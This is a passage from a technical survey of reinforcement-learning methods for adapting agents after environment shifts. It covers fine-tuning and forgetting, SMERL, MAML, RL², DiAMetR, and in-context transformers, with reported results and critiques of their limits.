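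Here the $J$s are training losses, and $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning, so the early updates stay close to the old training and are less likely to overwrite useful features. The researchers pretrained agents on recorded data and then let them interact with the environment for 500,000 steps, with five seeds per task. The gradual switch scored best overall among the methods they compared, but the environment did not change in these tests. After a key swap, the old objective would still favour carrying the yellow key to the door, so phasing it out slowly might prolong the mistake.

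### Forgetting what the agent hasn't reached yet

Fine-tuning can also make an agent forget behaviour it still needs. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into states close to the start and states far from it, which the agent reaches only once it can handle the close ones. The same weights control its behaviour in both, so practising near the start also changes what the agent would do farther on, where it collects no data to correct the damage. An agent stuck at the locked door could forget how to reach the goal on the other side.

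This can happen in two situations. In a state-coverage gap, the pretrained policy performs well in states far from the start but has never learned to handle the close ones. In an imperfect-cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of a good one, and its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the far states.

To test the state-coverage gap, the team used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with a sequence of dangerous rooms. They pretrained an agent from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game. The agent started reaching Room 7 after about 20 million steps. By then its success rate in that room had dropped considerably, and further training did not restore it to its original level.

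The same problem appeared in a robot task built from the Meta-World benchmark. In a single episode, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do only the last two. After 100,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate at pushing around the wall had fallen to zero, and over the whole run the fine-tuned policy did no better than one trained from scratch. An agent that also rehearsed its old behaviour completed all four parts 80% of the time.

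The imperfect-cloning gap appeared in *NetHack*, a game set in randomly generated dungeons. The pretrained policy had learned to copy a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded steps. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made the policy worse, but fine-tuning that protected against forgetting raised its score to more than 10,000.

Two of the protective methods add a penalty for departing from the old policy $\pi_*$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

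$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{stored states}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right]$$

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains the agent to copy the old policy in stored states from pretraining, while kickstarting (KS) does this in the states that the agent is visiting now. Kickstarting worked best in *NetHack*, where the old policy was decent from the start. It failed completely in the other two tasks because it made the agent copy the old policy in opening states that the policy had never learned to handle.

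Anyone applying such a penalty must know which behaviour to preserve. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that keeping a suboptimal policy can prevent improvement. For example, if the lava becomes harmless, rehearsing the old behaviour beside it would train the agent to keep taking the long way round.

### Stability, plasticity and the three regimes

Researchers call the preservation of earlier performance stability, and the capacity to learn from new data plasticity. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, turn both into quantities. They pretrain a policy $\pi_0$ on a recorded dataset, then fine-tune it through interaction, which produces a series of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$. The earlier knowledge, $J^*_{\text{off}}$, is the average return of $\pi_0$ or of the dataset, whichever is higher. The best return during fine-tuning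 then splits into three parts:

$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = J^*_{\text{off}} + \underbrace{\left(\min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*_{\text{off}}\right)}_{\text{stability}\ \le\ 0} + \underbrace{\left(\max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n)\right)}_{\text{plasticity}\ \ge\ 0}$$

If a policy starts at 0.6, falls to 0.2 and climbs to 0.8, its stability is −0.4, its plasticity is 0.6 and its improvement is 0.2. Stability and plasticity always add up to improvement, but their names can be misleading. For example, a policy that starts at 0.9, collapses to 0.1 and stays there has a plasticity of 0.8, even though it has learned nothing. Both measures are zero when a policy ignores a shortcut, so, like success rate, they don't show that it missed one.

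Under the framework, fine-tuning should protect the stronger source of knowledge by staying close to the pretrained policy if it outperforms the dataset, or by continuing to replay the dataset if the dataset is better. Li and colleagues tested this rule in 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method, with ten seeds each.

| Regime | Number of settings | Prediction | Prediction correct |
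|---|---|---|---|
| Superior: the policy beats the dataset | 32 | Protecting the policy works better | 24 |
| Comparable: they are about equal | 8 | Neither works clearly better | 2 |
| Inferior: the dataset beats the policy | 23 | Replaying the dataset works better | 19 |

The predictions were correct in 45 settings and the opposite of the result in three. Always predicting the same outcome would have been correct in at most 27, so comparing returns is informative. The comparison worked poorly where the policy and dataset had about equal returns, but most of the differences in those settings were small.

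In the superior regime, ordinary fine-tuning initially reduced normalised performance to an average of 0.40 below its earlier level, but the final improvement averaged 0.43. Keeping the conservative penalties from pretraining halved the drop to 0.20 but reduced the improvement to 0.32. These averages cover very different tasks, with standard deviations of roughly 0.25 to 0.36.

Li, Ni and colleagues add in *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*, a summary of the same work, that the drop in performance usually comes early. The measurements above span 500,000 steps, and an agent that had to stop after five episodes might stop at its lowest point. With a small budget, the more conservative method could be better even if it would perform worse over a longer run.

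Pretraining can reduce plasticity. In just over half of the settings in the inferior regime, replaying the dataset after resetting all the network's weights worked better than replaying it with the pretrained weights. This suggests the old weights were hindering learning, although a reset also removes a bad starting policy. A full reset is impractical with only a few episodes, because the agent has to relearn everything.

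The environment did not change in any of these 63 settings. After a shift, the returns recorded in the old dataset may no longer be attainable. A dataset of successful trips with the yellow key would show higher returns than the failing policy, and following the rule would mean replaying behaviour that no longer works. The comparison would at least have to use returns from the new environment.

### Changing fewer weights

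If updates to shared weights cause forgetting, it may help to leave most of them alone. Park and Lee (2025), in *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network*, place a small linear layer before and after a larger network, the backbone, which they train on several related tasks. On a new task, only the small layers change. If $g$ is the layer in front, $f$ the backbone and $h$ the layer behind it, the policy is

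$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = h\big(f(g(s))\big)$$

The idea is that the new task may be an old one with its states and actions rearranged. The proof that linear layers are enough assumes that one task's states are an exact reordering of the other's, which is rare in practice.

The tests gave simulated robots goals, speeds or directions outside the training range, and some changed the physics. Over ten seeds, the method did slightly better than TD3, a standard algorithm, on most tasks. Park and Lee acknowledge that it did not significantly reduce the amount of data needed. They also found that a backbone with random weights often worked well once the outer layers had adapted, so a good result doesn't mean the backbone's earlier training was useful.

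### Searching for a better input

Another option is to leave all the weights unchanged and search for a better input. A behavioural foundation model is a network that learns a large family of behaviours without rewards. Its input $z$, a vector of a few hundred numbers, selects one of these behaviours. Given a new reward function, the model finds the $z$ that best matches it and runs the corresponding behaviour.

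Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that this first choice is often not the best behaviour the model can produce. Their method LoLA improves it by drawing $m$ vectors around a current mean $\mu$ and running each from the same starting state. It then applies the policy gradient to the choice of vector:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\right)\nabla_\mu \log p_\mu(z_i)$$

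where $R_i$ is the return with vector $z_i$, including an estimate of the reward beyond the end of the run, and $p_\mu$ is the distribution from which LoLA draws the vectors. If three vectors earn 40, 50 and 90, their scores relative to the others are −30, −15 and +45, so the mean moves mainly towards the third.

The tests covered 64 tasks with five seeds each. After about 20 episodes, LoLA had improved on the zero-shot behaviour by about 10% on four simpler simulated bodies and 40% on a humanoid, without an initial fall in average performance. Fine-tuning the whole policy network caused much larger drops, and on the humanoid it wiped out the learned behaviour within a few steps. ReLA, which also adjusts $z$ but trains a small additional critic, initially lost performance on some tasks. This fits the idea that critic errors cause much of the initial fall.

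LoLA can return the simulator to any state it has already visited and try again, which a physical robot couldn't do. The team chose LoLA's settings by their performance across the test tasks, and the reported episodes don't include those used for this tuning. The search can find only behaviours that the model already contains. The physics stayed the same in these tests, so they don't show whether a new $z$ would be enough after a change such as a leg injury.

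### Keeping unaffected knowledge in a world model

In an ordinary world model, the same weights may represent several unrelated facts, so learning that one object has moved can disturb what the model knows about another. Balloch tries to prevent this with a concept bottleneck, a layer in which designated parts represent facts that people can name, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. Most of the information for predicting rewards and future observations has to pass through this layer. The training loss is

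$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{con}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \beta_{\text{orth}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss of the Dreamer world model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ penalises wrong concept predictions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$ keeps the named concepts separate from everything else the layer stores. The $\beta$s set the weight of each term.

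On a dataset of 90 robot manipulation tasks, the bottleneck identified concepts with a mean accuracy of 91.9%. Balloch concludes that embedding concepts helps an agent preserve knowledge and adapt. But the adaptation stage lasted a million steps, so it is still unclear whether the design helps within a few episodes.

The same thesis tests WorldCloner, a world model made of explicit rules, which can revise the rule about the door without changing the others. After the door's key changed in an eight-by-eight grid, WorldCloner took 980,000 steps to recover, compared with 2.25 million for PPO and 530,000 for DreamerV2, averaged over three runs. Episodes in this grid last at most 640 steps, so WorldCloner still needed at least 1,500 of them. It used less computation than DreamerV2, however, with 1.6 million policy updates compared with 382 million.

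### Driving with a steering offset

Some recent experiments come closer to a few-shot budget. Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, fine-tuned driving policies after every time step. The policies were recurrent networks that had learned by imitating human drivers. A running trace $e_t$ records how recent actions depended on the weights, so that a later reward can still strengthen or weaken them:

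$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\delta_t\, e_t$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how quickly the trace fades, $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error. In ordinary fine-tuning on a simulated track, all three network types improved over ten laps. The team then added a constant 0.2 radians to the steering angle. The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations for five pretrained networks of each type.

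| Network | Before the offset | With the offset, before fine-tuning | With the offset, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LrcSSM | −363 ± 243 | −391 ± 165 | −88 ± 441 |
| LRU | 181 ± 399 | −290 ± 433 | −116 ± 10 |
| CT-RNN | −230 ± 315 | −423 ± 391 | 143 ± 502 |

The means rose, but the spread is so wide that the ranking of the networks could easily be due to chance. Two of the three network types also ended above their pre-offset level. Their pretrained policies were poor, so part of the gain was probably ordinary learning that would have happened without a shift.

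On a physical one-tenth-scale car, most policies got worse at first during fine-tuning, even without a shift. Lemmel and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which starts with random weights. They then tested a CT-RNN policy in three trials with an offset of 0.1 radians. In the first, the reward per lap fell from 1,901 to −4,854 and then recovered to −1,708 at best, regaining 47% of the loss. The policy regained 27% in the second trial and 12% in the third, in which sunlight also disturbed the camera. In all three trials, the best lap after the shift earned far less reward than the last lap before it, although Lemmel and colleagues describe the final rewards as comparable to the initial ones. A person had to steer the car back whenever it strayed too far.

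A constant steering offset is a nearly neutral shift because the policy can cancel it by steering the other way. Only turns that need the full steering range become harder. Most of the remaining loss was therefore avoidable.

### Repairing a policy after a sensor fault

An agent may not receive rewards once it is in use. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with agreement among several networks. Each network learns to imitate the same expert but gets input from a different random selection of the sensors. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it can still act sensibly.

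Each network proposes an action $\mu_n$ along with a variance $\sigma_n^2$, which expresses its uncertainty. The system combines the proposals one at a time:

$$\bar\mu_n = \bar\mu_{n-1} + k_n\,(\mu_n - \bar\mu_{n-1}), \qquad k_n = \frac{\bar\sigma_{n-1}^2}{\bar\sigma_{n-1}^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ are the combined action and variance so far. If the combined variance is 1 and a confused network reports 9, then $k_n$ is 0.1 and the action moves only a tenth of the way towards that network's proposal. The final combined action then becomes the training target for every network, and the least certain networks get the strongest corrections.

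In the main test, shifting one joint-angle reading by 0.1 left Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, unable to walk. Over 100 episodes of fine-tuning, ensembles whose networks each received 50% or 70% of the sensor readings recovered close to their original performance. An ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not recover, and neither did any ensemble without fine-tuning. Lemmel and colleagues ran three seeds for each pretrained ensemble. When they set a sensor reading permanently to zero instead of shifting it, the robot recovered only partly.

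The method depends on some of the networks still producing suitable actions, so it is well suited to restoring an old skill after a fault, but not to finding a new one. If a safer or shorter route opened up, all the networks would still follow the expert's old route, and the updates would reinforce it.

### How few episodes, and what kind of shift?

Most of this evidence comes from budgets far larger than a handful of episodes, or from tests without an environment shift.

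| Study | Fine-tuning budget | A handful of episodes? | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues | Hundreds of grasps | No | Mostly neutral or close to it |
| Wołczyk and colleagues, *Montezuma's Revenge* | Over 20 million steps | No | A longer version of the task |
| Li and colleagues | 500,000 steps | No | None |
| Patil and colleagues | 500,000 steps | No | None |
| Sikchi and colleagues | First gains within 20 episodes, 300 in all | Nearly, but with extra resets | A new reward, with no earlier return to compare |
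| Balloch, concept bottleneck | 1 million steps | No | Beneficial, neutral and harmful by design |
| Lemmel and colleagues, driving | About ten laps | Yes | Close to neutral |
| Lemmel and colleagues, sensor faults | 100 episodes | No | Neutral for the constant offset, probably harmful for the dead sensor |

None of the studies with 100 episodes or fewer included a clearly beneficial shift. Their results therefore concern how quickly fine-tuning can restore or refine a behaviour, not whether a few episodes are enough to learn to exploit a new opportunity.

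## Can training prepare an agent to adapt within a few episodes?

Ordinary training produces a policy for one environment and does nothing to make it easy to change later. Other methods prepare the agent for change. An agent can learn several ways of doing the same task and switch between them when one stops working. It can also practise adapting on many tasks, so that a small weight update or a memory of recent episodes is enough to change its behaviour.

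### Learning several solutions to one task

Someone who often walks through a forest gets to know several paths, including slower ones, and can use another when a tree blocks the usual one. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, apply this idea in SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), which learns a set of policies in a single environment. The goal is a set $\bar\Pi$ with at least one good policy for every environment in a test set $\mathcal{S}$:

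$$\max_{\bar\Pi}\ \min_{M' \in \mathcal{S}}\ \max_{\pi \in \bar\Pi} J(\pi; M')$$

The inner maximum is what separates this from ordinary robust training. The agent may choose its policy after the environment has changed.

The agent can't practise in the test environments, so SMERL looks for variety in the original one, $M$. A single network receives an extra input $z$, for example a number from one to five, and each value of $z$ gives a different policy. Training maximises the mutual information $I(\tau; z)$, a measure of how much a trajectory $\tau$ reveals about which $z$ produced it:

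$$\max_\theta\ I(\tau; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_{\theta,z}; M) \ge J(\pi^*; M) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } z$$

The constraint keeps each policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, so the policies differ but all of them still do the task.

In each training episode, the algorithm picks a $z$ at random and runs the policy with it from start to finish. A second network, the discriminator $q$, estimates $z$ from each state along the way. If the return is close enough to the best, the agent earns a bonus for visiting states that give $z$ away:

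$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[J(\pi_{\theta,z}; M) \ge J(\pi^*; M) - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

With five equally likely values, $p(z)$ is 0.2. If the discriminator assigns the correct $z$ a probability of 0.8, the bonus is $\alpha \log 4$, or about $1.39\alpha$. If the state contains no information about $z$, the bonus is zero. SAC then updates the policy with this reward, and the discriminator learns from the same states. Kumar and colleagues first trained an ordinary SAC agent and used its return as the best return.

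To adapt, the agent runs each policy for one episode in the changed environment and keeps the policy with the highest return. It doesn't update any weights, and testing five policies takes five episodes.

### Obstacles, forces and failing motors

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah had to reach a goal, while Walker and Hopper had to move forward at a set speed. The researchers put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for a few time steps or switched off some of the motors, and made each disturbance gradually stronger.

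Over three seeds, SMERL was at least as robust as SAC in every combination of robot and disturbance, even when SAC also had five policies to choose from. All methods failed most tests when the disturbance was large. RARL, the adversarial method, withstood forces and motor failures better than a single SAC policy, but it handled obstacles worse despite training for five times as many steps. Another variant, which gave the diversity bonus in every episode regardless of return, was less consistent than SMERL but did better when Walker's motors failed.

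The table shows the returns of the five SMERL policies from one Hopper training run as the force on a joint increased.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 663.9 | 658.0 | 612.6 | 630.0 | 630.8 |
| 50 | 667.5 | 617.6 | 602.4 | 622.6 | 632.1 |
| 70 | 376.3 | 585.0 | 617.9 | 612.4 | 630.0 |
| 90 | 191.0 | 547.1 | 632.8 | 605.4 | 635.2 |

Policy 1 was the best without a force and by far the worst under the strongest force. An agent that switched to policy 5 would recover nearly all of the loss. But switching doesn't explain every good result. When HalfCheetah faced an obstacle, the policy that was best in training was also the best at every obstacle height, so the agent would have done just as well without switching.

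Trying every policy also lowers the agent's return during the trials. Under a force of 300, HalfCheetah's five policies had returns of −223, −357, −398, −1,239 and −424, the last from the policy that did best in training. Trying each policy once would give a total return about 520 points lower than running that policy five times. Switching to the policy that did best in the trials would then gain about 200 points per episode, so the agent would come out ahead after three more episodes.

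The best score from five single trials also tends to overstate the chosen policy's return, because returns are noisy. Suppose all five policies have a true average return of 600, and returns from individual episodes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. The best of the five trials will then average about 658. Kumar and colleagues avoided this error in their published scores by running the chosen policy five more times. But rerunning the policy doesn't correct a bad choice. With the same variation, choosing between two policies after one trial each would favor one with a true average of 580 over one with 600 about 39% of the time.

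The team also chose SMERL's $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ by testing HalfCheetah against an obstacle of one height. It tuned RARL and the variant the same way, so the comparison is fair, but this tuning relied on knowing what kind of change the agents would face.

### Which shifts does SMERL's guarantee cover?

SMERL provably finds the best set of policies for a "robustness set" of environments. A changed environment $M'$ belongs to this set if its optimal policy achieves a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the training environment $M$ and produces the same distribution of trajectories in both environments.

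In the lava grid, the safe route takes 40 steps and earns 0.64. In their robot tests, Kumar and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10% of the best return, which would be 0.064 here. Suppose a second door gives a 45-step route that earns 0.595, and then the first door jams. The 45-step route is now the best. Its return was within $\varepsilon$ of the best before the jam, and the route is unchanged from training, so this shift is in the set. A frozen policy that used the first door would earn nothing, while SMERL could switch to the second.

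Making the lava harmless fails both conditions. The new best policy crosses the lava, but in training an agent following it would have died there and earned zero. The policy's trajectories also differ between the two environments, because in training they end at the lava's edge. A larger $\varepsilon$ could satisfy the first condition but not the second.

The same reasoning applies to other shortcuts. If the reward function hasn't changed, identical trajectories earn identical returns. The optimal policy for the new environment, $\pi^*_{\text{new}}$, must therefore earn the same in both, and in the old environment it can't have earned more than the best policy did:

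$$G^*_{\text{new}} = J(\pi^*_{\text{new}}; M') = J(\pi^*_{\text{new}}; M) \le G^*_{\text{old}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\varepsilon \le \Delta^* \le 0$$

The robustness set therefore contains no beneficial shifts unless the rewards change. This follows from the definition rather than from the experiments, which used only disturbances meant to make the task harder. A policy not covered by the guarantee might still find a shortcut by luck.

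A route the agent has kept can also suit a beneficial change in rewards. If the 45-step route began to give a bonus of 0.3, its return would be 0.895, and an agent that had kept that route could take advantage of the bonus.

Even for harmful shifts, the guarantee is much weaker in practice than in theory. The proof requires at least as many values of $z$ as there are near-optimal deterministic policies. Two policies count as different even if they differ only in cells that neither enters, so a small grid may have billions. The robot experiments used five values. Kumar and colleagues expect the method to work when a change is local and leaves a good alternative, such as when a few new obstacles appear. They found that SMERL's return on Walker fell as the force increased and the best policy under that force did worse on the original task.

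### Practising adaptation with MAML

SMERL can only choose among policies it has already trained. Meta-learning instead trains an agent on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. MAML does this by searching for good starting weights in two nested loops.

For each training task $i$, the inner loop runs the current policy for $K$ episodes and makes an ordinary gradient update, which changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_i'$. The adapted policy then plays new episodes of the same task. The outer loop uses these to change the original weights, so that the next round of updates will work better:

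$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the negative of the average return on task $i$. It depends on the weights after adaptation, but the gradient is with respect to the weights before adaptation, so computing the gradient exactly requires second derivatives. In an image-recognition test, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* reports that omitting the second derivatives gave nearly the same accuracy and made computation about 33% faster.

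An example with two keys shows how MAML differs from ordinary training on the same tasks. Half of the tasks need the yellow key and half the blue one, and the agent can't tell which by looking. The right key earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. A policy that picks yellow with probability $p$ averages 0.5 whatever $p$ is, so ordinary training doesn't push $p$ toward any particular value. But the size of the expected gradient on each task is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an undecided policy and about 0.01 for one that picks yellow 99% of the time. The undecided policy therefore learns about 25 times as fast, so MAML's outer loop pushes $p$ toward 0.5.

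In the original MAML experiments, a point had to reach an unknown position in a square, and simulated robots had to run at an unknown speed or in an unknown direction. Policies trained with MAML improved much faster than policies trained on all the tasks in the ordinary way, and the robots trained with MAML did well after two or three updates. On some tasks, ordinary pretraining was worse than starting with random weights.

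Three updates still required 60 or 120 episodes, because each update used 20 episodes for most of the robot tasks and 40 for the others. The test tasks also came from the same range of positions, speeds and directions as the training tasks, so the results show fast learning within a familiar range but not recovery from an unfamiliar change.

### Adapting through memory with RL²

An agent can adapt in fewer episodes if it doesn't have to estimate a gradient. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network to adapt by changing its memory. During training, the weights update only once every $K$ episodes, while the memory changes throughout those episodes (*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The memory resets when a new task begins.

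Training counts the reward from all $K$ episodes, so a failed attempt can be worthwhile if it improves later ones. With two possible keys and four episodes, an agent that always picks the yellow key earns an average of 2. An agent that tries yellow first and remembers the result earns an average of 0.5 in the first episode and 1 in each of the other three, for an average total of 3.5. Nobody has to program this strategy, because it maximises the training reward. On small problems, Duan and colleagues found that their networks performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees. The method also worked on a navigation task with camera images.

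The training tasks determine what the agent learns to try, because it acts as if each change will be as common in use as it was in training. Suppose that harmless and lethal lava look the same, and that the agent has ten episodes in each grid. As calculated earlier, stepping into the lava once is worthwhile if it is harmless in more than about 19% of grids. The best policy with memory therefore tests the lava if it is harmless in 25% of the training grids, but not if it is harmless in only 5%. In the second case, the agent never gets the evidence that would change its behaviour.

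*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off with a robot cook. Training the robot in one kitchen is not designed to make later fine-tuning in a new one easier. Training it across many kitchens can teach it to search for the utensils and learn from what it finds. However, this requires much more training data, and the learned adaptation method may not suit kitchens unlike those in training. The extra training makes most sense when the robot will have to adapt often.

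### Preparing for different degrees of shift

*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes how adaptation can fail outside the training range. A robot trained to find goals inside a circle may search the circle efficiently but never look beyond it. In the paper's simplified analysis, the agent explores until an episode ends at the goal, then returns there every time. If each exploratory episode has a 1-in-50 chance of ending at the goal, the agent takes 50 episodes on average to find it, and if the chance is zero, it never adapts.

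Their method, DiAMetR, trains several meta-policies, meaning policies that adapt through memory as in RL². Each prepares for a different amount of change in the distribution of tasks:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{q:\ D(p_{\text{train}} \,\|\, q) \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim q}\left[\text{Regret}(\pi, M)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}$ is the training distribution, $q$ is a shifted one, and $D$ measures the difference between them. The regret is the average adaptation gap over $k$ episodes. One meta-policy trains with $\epsilon = 0$, meaning no shift, and the others train with increasingly large values. A large $\epsilon$ covers more tasks but makes the agent search more widely, and so slows it down when the goal is somewhere familiar.

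DiAMetR trains for tasks it has never encountered by learning a model that turns a vector into a reward function or a set of physical rules. An adversary then chooses vectors that produce difficult tasks, within the limit set by $\epsilon$. After a shift, the agent tries the meta-policies for $k$ episodes at a time and increasingly chooses those with the best results.

Ajay and colleagues tested DiAMetR on a walking robot, two robot arms and a simple robot in wind, with four seeds each. It matched or outperformed RL² and two other meta-learning methods at every degree of shift. Its performance fell as the shift increased, but more slowly than theirs, so its lead grew. Choosing among the meta-policies also worked better than fixing a medium or large $\epsilon$ in advance.

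The DiAMetR experiments included goals and wind speeds outside the training range. But choosing a meta-policy took up to 250 rounds of $k$ episodes (500 episodes if $k = 2$, for example), and the competing methods had the same amount of experience for fine-tuning. DiAMetR is therefore not a few-shot method for a single changed environment. It suits an agent that will face many tasks from the same shifted distribution, because it can adapt to each new task within $k$ episodes once it has chosen a meta-policy.

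The practical algorithm also departs from its stated objective, which is to find tasks with high regret. Its adversary instead searches for tasks with low return, which is equivalent only if every task has the same best attainable return. This matters for beneficial shifts because, as with worst-case training, an adversary that seeks low returns is unlikely to choose a grid where lava has become harmless.

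### In-context reinforcement learning

More recent systems replace the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer receives a record of past observations, actions and rewards as its context. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) describes in-context reinforcement learning as training a network on a distribution of tasks and then deploying it with fixed weights. It demonstrates a 15-layer transformer that estimates a policy's value function from its context, for tasks with different rewards and transitions. A network with fixed weights can therefore carry out part of a learning algorithm, although estimating values doesn't by itself produce good exploration.

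Two main methods train such an agent from recordings. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to predict the next action in other agents' complete learning histories, from early failures to later successes. In doing so, the transformer also learns to improve. A decision-pretrained transformer instead learns to predict what an expert would do, given a new observation and a jumbled set of steps from the task. In theory, its actions then reflect how likely each possible task is, given the evidence in the context.

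In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) used the second approach at a large scale. They trained a network with 928 million weights on about 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks, including walking, driving, manipulation and controlling building heating. They held out another 46 tasks for testing. On their scale, a random policy scores 0% and the expert that supplied the demonstrations scores 100%.

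With up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in its context, the agent scored 102% on new driving tasks and 78% to 100% in three areas of energy and process control. It also outperformed the original Vintix, a 2025 model based on algorithm distillation, in three of the areas where Polubarov and colleagues compared them, with the largest improvement, 63%, on new manipulation tasks from Meta-World.

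In a harder test, the agent started with an empty context and had to collect its own evidence. It did about as well as it had with demonstrations in eight of the ten areas, but worse on new Meta-World tasks and on tasks with two robot hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at using information but still limited in exploring to find it.

A high score from an empty context may not reflect adaptation. In four areas, the agent nearly matched the expert in its first episode on the training tasks, when it had little experience to learn from. The agent also has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks with the same format, so it can't run in an environment with a new format. These results therefore support adaptation to new tasks within familiar areas, but don't show that the agent can adapt to any shift.

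*VLRLA* (2026) applies the approach to robot policies that follow written instructions. It trains π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the robustness tests, on learning histories from six simulated manipulation tasks. The context includes rewards and an end-of-episode signal. Average success rose by 17.6 percentage points on those six tasks and by 7.3 points on six new ones, with some improvement on every task. A similar method without the reward and end signals did worse on three of the new tasks and equally well on the other three. Rewards in the context evidently help, but less than half of the average gain carried over to new tasks. The test used new tasks rather than changes to familiar ones, so it doesn't show whether the robot would notice an easier way to do something it already knew.

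### Is meta-learning better than fine-tuning?

Meta-learning needs a collection of training tasks, which ordinary training could also use. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained a single policy on many tasks at once and fine-tuned it on a new one. They compared this approach with the meta-learning methods RL², Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML) and PEARL, which summarises recent experience in a vector that it feeds to the policy.

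In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps to adapt to each of 20 new ones. Agents that had ordinary multi-task training followed by fine-tuning learned fastest and finished with the best scores. Agents trained with RL² didn't improve on the new levels at all. In a set of robot tasks with camera images, policies trained on ten tasks and then had to learn an eleventh. Fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL.

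Mandi and colleagues suggest that PEARL did poorly because the training tasks looked so different from one another that the policy could recognise each from a single image, and so never had to learn to use its experience. The study was designed around such tasks. It shows that meta-learning may bring no advantage on new tasks that are easy to recognise, but not that memory is useless for hidden changes. If lava looks the same whether or not it kills the agent, for example, the agent has to use experience to identify the task. Also, 2 million steps is far more than a few episodes.

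Patacchiola, Sun and colleagues (2023) used much less data in *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*. They created 154 variants of three simulated robots by changing the mass or length of a limb, the range of a joint, or the friction with the floor. They trained an expert on each variant to supply demonstrations. The fine-tuned policy had trained on only one standard version of its robot, whereas the meta-learned policy, based on MAML, had trained on many variants. The table gives the error in imitating the expert's actions (lower is better).

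| Demonstrations | Hopper, fine-tuning | Hopper, meta-learning | Walker, fine-tuning | Walker, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Meta-learning has a clear advantage with one demonstration, but the advantage mostly disappears by ten. Patacchiola and colleagues found no significant difference with 25 or 50 demonstrations. HalfCheetah followed the same general pattern, though results differed more across its variants.

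A third method beat both in most cases. It trained one policy, without an inner loop, to imitate experts on the same variants the meta-learner used, and then fine-tuned it. It did about as well as meta-learning with one demonstration and better with more. Much of the benefit of meta-learning seems to come from the variety of the training data rather than from practising the update.

This study tests the two methods that trained on variants on changes outside their training distribution. Each time, the researchers left one category of change, such as friction, out of training and tested only on that category. But the error measures how closely a policy copies the expert, not how well it does the task. Patacchiola and colleagues point out that a policy that already outperforms the expert would have to get worse to imitate it.

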